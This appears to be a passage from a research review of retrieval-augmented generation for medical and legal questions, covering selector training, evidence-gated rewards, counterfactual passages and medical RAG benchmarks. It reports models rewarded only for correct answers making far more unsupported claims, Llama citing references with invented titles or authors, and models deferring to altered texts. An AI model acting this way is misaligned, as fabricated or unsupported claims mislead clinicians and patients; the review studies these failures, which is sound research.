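Training worked best when half the texts contained the answer and half lacked it. This even split raised the share of question pairs that Llama 3.1 8B handled correctly from 39.5% to 75.3% for single-passage questions, and from 30.0% to 61.0% for questions that combine several facts. Models trained only on texts that lacked the answer never handled both versions of a question correctly, and two Llama models trained only on texts that contained it answered every question they should have declined.

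How questions were paired with texts in training also mattered. In one experiment, every multi-fact question came with a text that contained the answer, and every single-passage question came with a text that did not. Llama 3.1 8B learned to recognise the type of question instead of checking the text. It answered 63.4% of the multi-fact questions it should have declined, and declined 61.7% of the single-passage questions it could have answered.

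A similar shortcut could easily appear in medicine. If the training data teaches the model to follow only British guidelines and reject only American ones, the model may learn to reject documents with American spelling. A safer design would pair each passage with both a patient it covers and a patient it does not.

### Rewarding the evidence as well as the answer

A model that searches for documents and then answers can earn a reward for correctness without using what it found. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, measured this in a medical agent based on Qwen2.5 7B. They first trained it to imitate good examples, then used reinforcement learning with two different rewards. One counted only the final answer. The other was:

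reward = correct × gate + 0.5 × support + 0.2 × search relevance − 0.1 × share of search budget used

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. An entailment model estimates the probability that each claim in the explanation follows from the source it cites. If every probability is above 0.7, the gate is 1 and support is their average. Otherwise, the gate is 0 and support is −0.5.

Suppose the answer is correct and its three claims score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40. The third claim fails, so the first two terms of the reward add up to −0.25. If the third claim had scored 0.85, those terms would have added up to 1.45. The gate prevents two well-supported claims from offsetting an invented one.

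| Training | Exam accuracy | Claims without valid support | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 50.5 |
| Reward for the answer only | 74.6% | 31.8% | 51.3 |
| Reward with the gate | 75.1% | 4.7% | 64.5 |

Rewarding only the answer made the model more accurate but nearly doubled the share of claims with no citation or with one that did not support them. The gated reward fixed this with no loss of accuracy. The safety score comes from a separate set of 1,000 open-ended consultations, which another language model graded.

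Chen, Zhang and Cai also replaced the retrieved evidence with irrelevant text. Accuracy fell by 17 points for the model trained with the gate and by 5 for the one rewarded only for answers. The larger drop confirms that the gated model used its documents, but also means that it depends more on a good selector. Like other entailment tests, the gate cannot detect an outdated guideline.

### The same passage can call for opposite responses

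A clinical or legal system has to follow a supplied guideline that contradicts what it learned in training, because the rules may have changed since then. It also has to reject a supplied guideline that does not apply. Researchers have used the same dataset, ConFiQA, to train models for each behaviour. It pairs questions with an accurate passage and a counterfactual one, in which some facts have been changed.

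*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) trains a model to follow counterfactual passages, in which facts have been changed. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning on questions a model can answer without the passage makes it rely more on memory, and counterfactual passages force it to read what it is given. Zhang, Peng and colleagues also count following such passages as correct. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) instead rewards the model for ignoring the changed facts and giving the true answer. Either choice can be right, because a contradiction between a passage and the model's memory doesn't by itself show whether the passage is an update or an error.

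The method in *Resisting Contextual Interference*, called Knowledgeable-R1, has the model write several answers without documents and several with them. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Training then takes the answers written without documents and adjusts how likely the model is to give them when the documents are in the prompt. The size of the adjustment depends on:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

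Suppose the passage is wrong, three of four answers from memory are correct, and one of four answers written with the passage is correct. Over all eight answers, the mean and standard deviation of the reward are both 0.5. A correct answer from memory therefore has an advantage of +1, and training makes the model more likely to give it despite the passage. A wrong answer from memory has an advantage of −1, but the method multiplies this penalty by a number between 0.01 and 1 so that the model does not stop relying on its memory. On ConFiQA, this number settled at 0.01 within eight training steps, which left almost no direct penalty for wrong answers from memory. Answers that used a correct passage still earned rewards, which limited the harm.

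The next table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B, averaged over ConFiQA's three sets of questions.

| Training | Correct passages | Wrong passages |
|---|---|---|
| None, tested without passages | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| None | 68.8% | 10.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on both kinds | 74.8% | 22.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, always with passages | 78.3% | 24.2% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 77.2% | 36.9% |

The method scored about 13 points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning with wrong passages and about one point lower with correct passages. The trained model did better with a wrong passage than the untrained model did with none, so some of the gain must come from something other than rejecting bad text. The trained model may have become better at recalling this kind of fact.

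The trade-off is clearer in the cases where the passage and the model's memory disagree and one of them is right. On the questions with several changed facts, the results were:

| Training | Memory right, passage wrong | Memory wrong, passage right |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, always with passages | 46.5% | 72.2% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 79.6% | 69.1% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 with less reward for using passages well | 82.8% | 66.8% |

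The last column corresponds to a new guideline that the model has not learned, and accuracy there falls as the model becomes more sceptical. On ConFiQA's simplest questions, however, Knowledgeable-R1 improved both abilities slightly, so improving one does not always weaken the other.

These figures allow a rough estimate of when scepticism is worthwhile. If w is the share of such disagreements in which the passage is wrong, Knowledgeable-R1 beats ordinary reinforcement learning when:

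33.1 × w > 3.1 × (1 − w)

This holds when w is above about 9%. An open web search probably exceeds that level, but a hospital's well-maintained collection of current guidelines might not. A better selector lowers w, which reduces the value of training the generator to be sceptical. The estimate treats both errors as equally serious, which may not be true in a real clinic.

### Testing both abilities on the same model

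In *HealthContradict* (2025), Zhang, Bornet and colleagues gave models yes-or-no health questions with a correct document, an incorrect one, or both. The dataset has 920 pairs of contradictory documents for 81 questions. Comparing the Meditron3 models with the general models they were fine-tuned from shows how training on medical data changed performance in each case.

| Model | No document | Correct document | Incorrect document | Both, correct first | Both, incorrect first |
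|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Meditron3 8B (from Llama) | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.3% | 76.7% | 54.7% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Meditron3 7B (from Qwen) | 83.8% | 87.6% | 41.5% | 70.2% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |

Medical fine-tuning improved the Llama model's accuracy with both correct and incorrect documents. It raised the Qwen model's accuracy with correct documents by 11 points but lowered its accuracy with incorrect ones by 13. The scores with incorrect documents partly measure how closely the models followed instructions, because the prompt told them to answer from the text they received.

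In law, models follow altered sources even when the prompt allows them to doubt the text. For *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how European Union acts repeal, correct or extend one another. They gave models either the original acts or versions with changed dates, scope or legal relationships. They also ran a similar test on MedQA exam questions.

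| Model | EU law: none | EU law: correct text | EU law: altered text | Medicine: none | Medicine: correct text | Medicine: altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 11.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 84.1% | 86.4% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 89.7% | 18.8% |

Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the altered acts steered the two stronger models toward wrong answers. These models also gained more from the correct acts than Llama did. Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models defer more to false authority. This conclusion fits the legal results better than the medical ones, where gpt-oss-120b resisted altered text far better than Llama. The test is also harsh, because a reader who does not remember the original act cannot detect a changed date.

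Models can accept supplied evidence that any reader should doubt. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions that ask which treatment worked better in a set of clinical trials, after replacing one treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated drug, an everyday object or a toxic substance. The models mostly accepted the results as they stood. Even when the prompt told them to be sceptical, replacing the real treatment raised the share of "uncertain" answers by an average of less than 13 percentage points for every model, and neither larger size nor medical fine-tuning made a clear difference. In some reasoning traces, the model noticed a problem but explained it away, for example by interpreting "SIM card" as a flat material that the body might absorb.

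The questions were about the trials, so summarising them accurately was defensible. A clinical system would still need to warn the user, and training that rewards only agreement with the supplied text does not teach it to do so.

### Do stronger generators make trained selectors unnecessary?

If a generator could recognise every document that does not apply, a simple search that returns many candidates would be enough. Some results suggest this may be possible. GPT-4o did much better than the small general models when given two contradictory health documents, and in experiments by Luo and colleagues, extra long documents barely affected Gemini 3.5 Flash.

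However, targeted training can matter more than size. Given the top search result, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained by Yoran and colleagues answered 45.7% of Google queries correctly, compared with 42.4% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 without that training. When neither model was given passages, the larger one did better, with 38.4% correct compared with 34.1%.

Newer models still have this problem. Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested 39 open models, and 35 of them answered when the text lacked the answer much more often than they declined when the text contained it. Qwen3.6 27B answered 27.9% of the questions its text did not support, and 56.6% when it reasoned at length first. The best model, Qwen3.5 9B, handled both versions of a question correctly 64.4% of the time. In most model families, larger models were more likely to answer from memory when the text lacked the answer. None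 of these models had received the paired training, which might improve them considerably.

Whether a generator can reject the wrong guideline or statute depends largely on whether the prompt contains the fact that rules it out. Like a reranker, a strong generator can reject a passage about healthy kidneys for a patient with kidney disease, but it cannot recognise an undated old edition unless it learned about the update in training. In tests by Bergamaschi and colleagues, even the strongest Gemini model scored lower with the wrong edition than with no document.

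Labeling each passage with its issuer, country and dates would help the generator reject passages that don't apply, but only if it uses the labels. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) found that models identified whether a provision came from a civil code or from the earlier statute with 88% to 100% accuracy. When the old law governed a case, however, they did much worse at choosing the correct version and usually chose the newer one. A date rule in the selector avoids this error by removing the wrong version before the model reads it.

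Stronger generators therefore reduce the need to filter out plainly off-topic passages, but they are a poor substitute for rules about date, place and authority. They also cannot use a document the selector failed to find. Most of the training experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear how much the same training would help a leading model. A useful test would give such a model two dated guidelines, a new one that contradicts what it learned in training and an old one that agrees with it, and count how often the model follows the new one.

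## Whether better selection improves medical answers

Recent studies conflict on whether retrieval improves medical answers, and few measure what a trained selector adds. Retrieval tends to help when the model can't answer correctly on its own and the search finds a passage that contains the answer. A trained filter has improved some results, mainly when combined with better search queries.

### The first medical benchmark

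Much of the early optimism about medical RAG came from *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024). They built a software toolkit called MedRAG and used it to test 41 combinations of document collection, retriever and language model on MIRAGE, their collection of five sets of multiple-choice questions. Retrieval raised accuracy by up to 18% compared with step-by-step reasoning by the same model without documents. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which newer models have since replaced.

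The benchmark by Xiong and colleagues showed that retrieved documents could improve exam scores. However, three of its five question sets, which held most of the questions, were exams without labels for which documents support each answer. Xiong and colleagues could therefore check the retriever's results only on the other two sets. They left cross-encoder rerankers to later work.

### Expert judgements of each stage

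In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim and colleagues had 18 medical experts judge the retrieved passages and the answers separately. The study used 100 questions that patients had sent to doctors online and 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The researchers split the reference answers into statements and kept 1,925 "must-have" ones, facts that a complete answer needs.

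For each question, MedCPT, the retriever trained on PubMed clicks, found 16 passages in a collection of research abstracts, textbooks, clinical guidelines, medical reference articles and Wikipedia. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B then answered every question with and without the passages. The experts made 80,502 judgements. They compared passages with must-have statements, traced the models' references back to passages, and checked whether each statement in an answer was true and whether the answers included the must-have statements.

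Three measures describe the search results:

precision@k = relevant passages in the top k / k

miss@k = questions with no relevant passage in the top k / all questions

coverage@k = must-have statements supported by at least one passage in the top k / all must-have statements

Suppose an answer needs four facts, and eight of the 16 retrieved passages support the same fact while the other eight support none. Precision@16 is 50%, but coverage@16 is 25%. Filtering out the eight irrelevant passages would raise precision to 100% and leave coverage unchanged. The table shows the results for the top 16 passages.

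| Measure | Patient questions | Exam questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 28.1% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| Miss rate | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Coverage | 40.0% | 25.6% | 32.8% |

The experts counted a passage as relevant only if it fully or partly supported at least one must-have statement. Retrieval did worse on the exam questions, probably because they include long patient histories with many details that the retriever tries to match but that have little to do with the answer.

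Retrieval failures were concentrated in certain questions. If every passage had an independent 21.7% chance of being relevant, only about 2% of questions would have no relevant passage among 16. The actual figure was 31%. A filter could help only with the remaining questions, which had about five relevant passages each.

### How irrelevant passages affected the answers

Both models cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. GPT-4o cited an average of 2.6 irrelevant and 1.8 relevant passages per question, and Llama cited 1.6 irrelevant and 1.2 relevant. The models showed some ability to select, since about 42% of the passages they cited were relevant, compared with 22% of those they received. But GPT-4o cited only 49% of the relevant passages available to it, and Llama 28%.

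Llama also drew 38% of its references from memory instead of the retrieved passages. The researchers could not confirm the existence of 77% of these, and many had made-up titles or authors.

In the experiment, adding documents brought no visible improvement. The share of answers free of factual errors fell by 6 points from 68.0% for GPT-4o and by 1 point from 39.5% for Llama. The share of individual statements that were correct fell by less than 2 points for each model. The exact size of GPT-4o's drop is uncertain because it amounts to a net loss of 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately on which statements were true.

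When Llama cited a relevant passage, 93.8% of its statements were correct, compared with 85.5% when it cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. Some of this difference may be because questions with good search results are also easier to answer. The next table avoids that problem by comparing how often answers included the same must-have statements with and without retrieval.

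| Supporting passage | GPT-4o: no documents | GPT-4o: with documents | Llama: no documents | Llama: with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 68.2% | 71.7% | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 65.3% | 60.6% | 57.2% | 56.0% |
| Not retrieved | 64.2% | 62.1% | 51.3% | 44.8% |

The last row is the most informative because it does not depend on what the model cited. When the search missed a fact, Llama was 6.5 points less likely to mention it than when it had no documents. Since the search missed about two-thirds of the must-have facts, these losses outweighed the gains from the facts it found.

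Some of the errors came from passages that were accurate but did not apply to the question. Without retrieval, GPT-4o correctly called a level of 28 ng/mL normal for prolactin, a hormone involved in milk production. With retrieval, it called the same level abnormal, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 that did not fit the patient in the question. Asked about the safest single dose of the painkiller Advil, it answered 400 mg, a dose that appeared repeatedly in retrieved studies with other purposes. When the question was whether poison ivy is contagious, the retrieved text was about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama described her instead of the plant.

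### Training a filter on the experts' labels

Kim and colleagues then tried to fix both the search and the selection. For selection, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to read a question and one passage and answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the passage contains supporting evidence. They trained it on the experts' labels for 3,200 question-passage pairs, 16 passages for each of the 200 questions.

| Filter | Precision | Recall | F1 |
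|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 48.3% | 56.6% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 69.7% | 32.4% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 59.2% | 65.7% | 62.3% |

The trained filter was the best overall but still far from reliable. These figures imply that, from a typical set of 16 passages, of which 3.5 are relevant, it would keep about 2.3 relevant and 1.6 irrelevant ones. It would therefore remove nearly seven-eighths of the irrelevant passages but also a third of the relevant ones. GPT-4o was stricter, and a larger share of the passages it kept were relevant, but it discarded two-thirds of the relevant passages.

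To improve the search, the researchers had the model reason its way to an answer first, then used that reasoning as the search query instead of the question. The reasoning reduces a long patient history to the relevant facts and adds medical terms that a short question leaves out. On MedQA, the trained filter classified 32% of the passages retrieved this way as relevant, up from 13% when the question was the query. However, a wrong first answer could lead the search toward passages that support it.

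They tested the changes separately and together on up to 500 questions from each of five exam collections. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with more answer options, and MedXpertQA contains questions at the level of specialist exams. The table shows Llama's accuracy with 32 passages.

| Evidence | MedQA | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | MedMCQA | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 67.2% | 73.8% | 62.0% | 52.8% | 13.6% |
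| Ordinary retrieval | 63.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% | 62.0% | 18.0% |
| With filter | 70.2% | 76.0% | 60.2% | 63.4% | 17.2% |
| With rewritten query | 73.0% | 77.2% | 61.8% | 63.0% | 18.6% |
| With both | 74.0% | 80.0% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 21.8% |

The headline gain of 12 points on MedMCQA is the difference between the full system and the model answering without documents. Ordinary retrieval supplied 9.2 of those points, so the filter and the rewritten query together added only 2.8. On MedQA, ordinary retrieval lowered the score, and adding the filter and the rewritten query raised it by 10.4 points over ordinary retrieval.

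Compared with ordinary retrieval, filtering alone gained 6.6 points on MedQA but lost 4.0 on MMLU-Pro and 0.8 on MedXpertQA. Averaged over the five collections, the filter added about 1.1 points, the rewritten query 2.4, and the two together 4.4. The combination probably works better because the rewritten query brings in more relevant passages, along with noise that the filter can then remove. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) similarly found that, on MedQA with a collection of textbooks, the best system combined vector search, a rewritten query and a cross-encoder reranker.

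Changing the retriever mattered less. With both improvements and 32 passages, Llama averaged about 59% to 61% over the five collections whether the search used MedCPT, BM25 or a newer general embedding model. The filter was trained only on MedCPT's results, so it seems to carry over to other retrievers.

GPT-4o benefited much less. Without documents, it scored 92.2% on MedQA, 93.0% on MMLU and 86.4% on MMLU-Pro. Ordinary retrieval lowered all three scores at every setting, and the full system did not raise any of them above these baselines. The full system did improve scores on the harder collections, by up to 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA.

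These "up to" figures are somewhat optimistic because they use whichever of six passage counts scored best on the test questions. Llama's larger gains are too big for this to explain, but GPT-4o's are less certain. The exam tests also didn't include an untrained filter, so they don't show how much of the trained filter's benefit came from the experts' labels.

### A larger study with smaller effects

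Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested many more combinations and found little benefit from retrieval. They ran five open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on seven sets of open-ended questions and three sets of multiple-choice questions. Four retrieval methods searched four collections: PubMed abstracts, medical textbooks, general questions and answers from Yahoo, and doctors' replies on a consultation website. The top five results went directly to the generator.

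ROUGE-L scored answers to the open questions from 0 to 100 by the word sequences they shared with reference answers. The largest average gain was 1.2 points, for Llama 3.1 8B with PubMed abstracts. Most of that gain came from one set of research questions based on PubMed, where the score rose from 21.7 to 27.4. On the other six sets, most changes were below one point, and many were negative.

The multiple-choice results were worse. The next table gives average accuracy over three exams, with each model's least and most helpful collection.

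| Model | No documents | Least helpful collection | Most helpful collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75.7% | 68.6% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.3% | 79.7% | 81.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.4% | 82.3% | 86.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.6% | 84.0% | 84.9% |

Retrieval raised the score in only two of the 20 combinations of model and collection, both times by half a point or less. The losses were often larger than the 1 to 2 points that the paper describes as the usual limit of retrieval's overall effect. For example, retrieving PubMed abstracts cut Mistral's accuracy on MedMCQA from 72.6% to 61.3%.

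The scores without documents are hard to reconcile with other work. Llama 3.1 8B scored 80.8% on MedMCQA here, but 52.8% on a sample of the same exam in tests by Kim and colleagues. Different prompts and samples could explain some of the 28-point gap, but probably not all of it. Whatever the cause, a model that already answers four in five questions correctly has less to gain from documents.

### Did the models fail to use good evidence?

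Nourbakhsh and colleagues argue that the main obstacle is the models' weak use of evidence, more than retrieval quality, because answers changed little when they switched retrievers or collections. But this would also happen if all the retrievers returned mostly irrelevant passages. MedCPT was one of the four methods here, and only about a fifth of its passages were relevant in the expert evaluation. Comparing retrievers that all return poor passages reveals little about how good passages would affect the answers.

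The study also used no reranker or filter and trained no selector, so it did not compare ordinary selection with trained selection. Its limitations section lists reranking and filtering among the methods it left out.

A further problem is that ROUGE-L may not detect a better answer. Without documents, replacing Llama 3.1 8B with the 70-billion-parameter version raised the average score on open questions from 13.1 to 14.2, about as much as the smaller model gained from PubMed abstracts. The paper concludes that the choice of model matters much more than retrieval, but on these questions the larger model and retrieval each raised ROUGE-L only slightly.

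One smaller experiment tests more directly how models use evidence. The researchers selected 100 yes/no/maybe research questions for which a language model had judged that every retrieval method found enough information. They then added 20 unrelated documents to the same evidence. The table shows accuracy with BM25.

| Model | No documents | Sufficient evidence | Evidence plus 20 unrelated documents |
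|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 58% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 66% | 26% |
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 51% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41% | 38% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38% | 35% | 25% |

The middle column partly supports their explanation. Even with sufficient evidence, the best model answered a third of the questions incorrectly, and the Qwen models did no better than they did without documents. However, a 72-billion-parameter model scored only 35%, close to the 33% expected from random guessing. It could have scored that low because it answered "maybe" too often or had trouble with the answer format, even if it interpreted the evidence correctly.

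The last column is an argument for better selection. Removing the 20 unrelated documents would raise Llama 70B's accuracy by 40 points. These documents were probably easy to recognise as irrelevant, so even a simple filter might recover much of the loss. The researchers offer weak use of evidence as only one possible explanation and say they did not measure it directly.

### HIV questions and guidelines that do not cover them

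Clinical guidelines are a narrower source than research abstracts or web forums, but they do not always contain the answer. Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026) wrote 63 open-ended questions about HIV for *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*. The questions ranged from basic facts to detailed patient cases, and some had misleading remarks added. GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 5 against reference answers checked by clinicians.

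Llama 3.1 8B and MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, also answered questions using excerpts from American, European and World Health Organization guidelines. Their scores for understanding, reasoning and medical knowledge fell slightly. The guidelines did not cover many of the questions. For example, when asked which cells HIV mainly infects, one model replied that the excerpts did not contain this information, although it might well have recalled this textbook fact without them.

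The researchers then removed the questions for which a model had said that the guidelines lacked the answer. In this smaller set, retrieval improved Llama's scores on both kinds of patient question but lowered its scores on basic questions. With retrieval, MedGemma improved only on the simpler patient questions and did worse on basic questions and complex cases.

This is useful evidence that the contents of the collection matter, but it rests on very few questions. There were only ten simpler patient questions even before the removals. Removing questions based on the models' own replies also makes retrieval look better than it would in practice, where a system has to handle those questions too. Checking for sufficient evidence would address this problem more directly than improving the ranking of the same excerpts.

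### Questions written from one German guideline

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) found much larger benefits in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*. They wrote 50 questions based on the German national guideline on mouth cancer and tested five models on them, with and without passages from the guideline. Their system combined word matching with vector search, reranked the top 20 passages with an off-the-shelf cross-encoder, and gave the models the top five. Those five contained the reference evidence 92% of the time.

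Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded accuracy from 1 to 5 without being told which answers had used the guideline. It also flagged answers with false or invented content.

| Model | Accuracy: no guideline | Accuracy: with guideline | False content: no guideline | False content: with guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 36% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 64% | 4% |
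| gpt-oss-120b | 3.62 | 4.34 | 58% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 28% | 4% |

The three weaker models gained 0.72 to 0.94 points. DeepSeek gained 0.36 and GPT-5 gained 0.30, too little to rule out chance. Part of this difference may arise only because the strong models already scored near the top of the scale. On 25 additional questions, DeepSeek gained 1.24 points, as much as the weaker Mistral, and GPT-5 gained 0.64. A strong model can therefore benefit substantially when a question requires details that the model can't supply on its own.

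Human experts also scored the answers and found a similar average gain. However, they correctly guessed whether an answer had used the guideline 98.5% of the time, so the researchers gave their scores little weight. The researchers note that the automated grader may share the experts' bias, because they had validated it against those experts' scores. A preference for long answers is unlikely to explain the result, since retrieval shortened the average answer from 484 words to 264.

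False content fell consistently across all five models, from 42% to 4% on average. The grader compared each answer with the German recommendation, so some of the original errors may have been advice that is valid outside Germany, though a German surgeon would still want them corrected.

DeepSeek's results also give a rough idea of what better selection could add. It scored 4.08 without the guideline, 4.44 with retrieved passages and 4.96 when the researchers supplied the correct section. In this last, oracle condition, none of its answers contained false content. Replacing the retrieved passages with the correct section raised the score by 0.52, more than the 0.36 gained by adding retrieved passages in the first place. This was one model on one guideline, but it suggests that a generator can use good evidence well if the selector finds it.

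### Why the results differ

The most important difference is probably whether the collection contained the answer and the search could find it. Vollmer and colleagues searched one 156-page document that was the source of both the questions and the reference answers. Kim and colleagues searched tens of millions of texts, and their top 16 passages supported only a third of the necessary facts. A hospital's own guideline collection falls somewhere between the two. It is much smaller than PubMed but may contain many similar documents and old editions, which Vollmer and colleagues' test did not include.

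The type of question matters too. Exams mostly test established medical knowledge, which models learn from many sources during training. Questions about how strongly a particular guideline recommends a treatment are harder to answer from memory. This helps explain why GPT-5 without retrieval produced false content in 28% of its answers about the German guideline, while the older GPT-4o scored 92% on MedQA, also without retrieval.

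Stronger models usually have less to gain from retrieval. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* (Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 449 cardiology exam questions, with and without access to 123 guideline and textbook documents. All 14 improved with access, nine of them by more than chance would explain. Llama 3.1 8B gained 32.6 points, while DeepSeek R1, the best model, gained only 1.2.

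Llama's gain is less impressive than it looks because, without documents, the model tended to choose option A and scored about 25%. Adding documents removed that tendency. Strong models did not all behave like DeepSeek R1; Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 76.6% to 86.0%. Each model also wrote its own search queries, so some of the differences between models may reflect how well they searched.

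Arithmetic accounts for part of the pattern. *RAG-X* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which retrieval multiplied the odds of a good result (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 1.35. If this ratio held for every model, retrieval would raise accuracy from 50% to 57%, but from 90% to only 92%. The same odds ratio therefore produces a much smaller gain in accuracy for a strong model, which is harder to detect.

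A more capable model can also make better use of what it reads. *MRAG* (2026), a benchmark with tasks in English and Chinese, reports that retrieval improved results on all of its tasks and that larger models benefited more. Both patterns can hold, because a larger model may gain more when the documents contain something new to it and less when it already knows the answer.

The choice of measure can hide a real improvement or create an apparent one. In the HIV study, the reference answer to one question was the parasite *Cryptosporidium parvum*. Gemini 2.5 Pro named *Cryptosporidium* and explained its reasoning, but scored only 0.15 out of 1 on word overlap. Across nine answers, word overlap had a correlation of only 0.24 with clinicians' ratings of medical knowledge, too low to distinguish from chance in a sample that small. GPT-4o's grades for medical knowledge had a correlation of 0.69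 with the clinicians' ratings.

Measures of word overlap can also favour retrieval. In *Medical QA dialogue datasets in RAG systems performance evaluation and ChatGPT optimization*, Muhetaer, Yusupu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 past conversations between Chinese doctors and patients. Its answers' overlap with doctors' real replies rose by 12.6%, though some of the increase may come from imitating the style of the retrieved replies. Three experts also preferred the new answers.

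### How much depends on older models

Many of these results come from models that developers have since replaced. The clearest cases are the 2024 benchmark and the gains for GPT-3.5. The expert evaluation used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and the 2026 study by Nourbakhsh and colleagues used only Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral 7B. The HIV study tested retrieval on two fairly small models. Tarabanis and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or before, and the newest generators in the German study are from later in 2025.

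Newer models will probably be less easily misled by plainly irrelevant passages, so the losses measured with these older models may overstate the harm today. The retrieval figures should stay relevant for longer, because MedCPT would find the same passages whichever model uses them, and it was the most common retriever among the 29 medical systems that Kim and colleagues surveyed. Guidelines are also still needed, since even the strongest Gemini model that Bergamaschi and colleagues tested wrote better plans with the right document.

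Kim and colleagues suggest that developers use a small validation set to decide whether their own system should retrieve documents at all. The set must still be large enough to detect small effects, which are common. If retrieval changed whether the answer was correct for 20 of 100 questions, at least 15 of those changes would have to be improvements, a net gain of 10 points, for the usual statistical test to show a significant difference. Most gains from better selection in these studies were smaller, so detecting them would take several hundred questions.

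## New errors that trained selection introduces, and how to test for them

A higher average score can hide questions on which a trained selector does worse than it did before training. Some of its errors come from the training. Others occur with any retriever, but training for relevance doesn't remove them and can make them harder to notice.

### Passages that confirm a mistaken premise

Someone who wrongly believes that shark cartilage cures cancer might ask how it stops tumours. A selector trained on relevance will look for text about cartilage stopping tumours, and an article promoting the cure may match the question better than one debunking it. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, use this example to introduce CoRM-RAG, a selector that they train to find passages strong enough to correct the user. They define the value of passage d for question x as:

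U(d, x) = probability that the generator answers correctly, given d and a version of x that contains a mistake or distraction

One estimate used about 10,000 Google queries with known answers. A language model altered each query in five ways, using three kinds of alteration that don't change the correct answer.

| Alteration | Original question | Altered question |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | Who painted the Mona Lisa? | In Michelangelo's portrait that we call the Mona Lisa, who did the painting? |
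| Mistaken background belief | Who is the CEO of Apple? | Steve Jobs still runs Apple today, who's the CEO? |
| Distraction | Who painted the Mona Lisa? | The same question, followed by a sentence about the eyes of the mantis shrimp |

The researchers searched with the original question and with each altered one, so the candidates included misleading passages that a mistaken question retrieves. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model then answered every altered question using each candidate passage. A passage that led to the right answer for four of the five versions scored 0.8.

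These scores train the "evidence critic", a cross-encoder that reranks passages. Each training example contains an altered question, one passage that worked for at least one version of the question, and ten that never worked. The first part of the loss rewards the critic for ranking the useful passage first. Since the other ten passages all score zero, this part treats a passage that worked once the same as one that worked every time. The second part uses the full score, and trains the critic to output a probability of about 0.8 for a passage that scored 0.8. Developers can then set a minimum probability and have the system decline to answer when no passage reaches it.

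The table shows accuracy with Qwen3 8B as the generator, when every system had to answer every question.

| Selector | Original questions | Altered questions | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-encoder retriever | 45.8% | 39.5% | 6.3 |
| Off-the-shelf cross-encoder | 46.1% | 40.9% | 5.2 |
| Cross-encoder trained on the same data, one passage at a time | 54.3% | 48.0% | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o as reranker | 54.5% | 51.0% | 3.5 |
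| CoRM-RAG | 53.9% | 52.6% | 1.3 |

Adding mistaken questions to ordinary training raised both scores by 7 to 8 points over the off-the-shelf model, but the trained model still lost 6.3 points when the questions contained mistakes. CoRM-RAG's method of comparing passages within a group removed most of that loss and took about 0.2 seconds per question, compared with about 20 seconds for GPT-4o.

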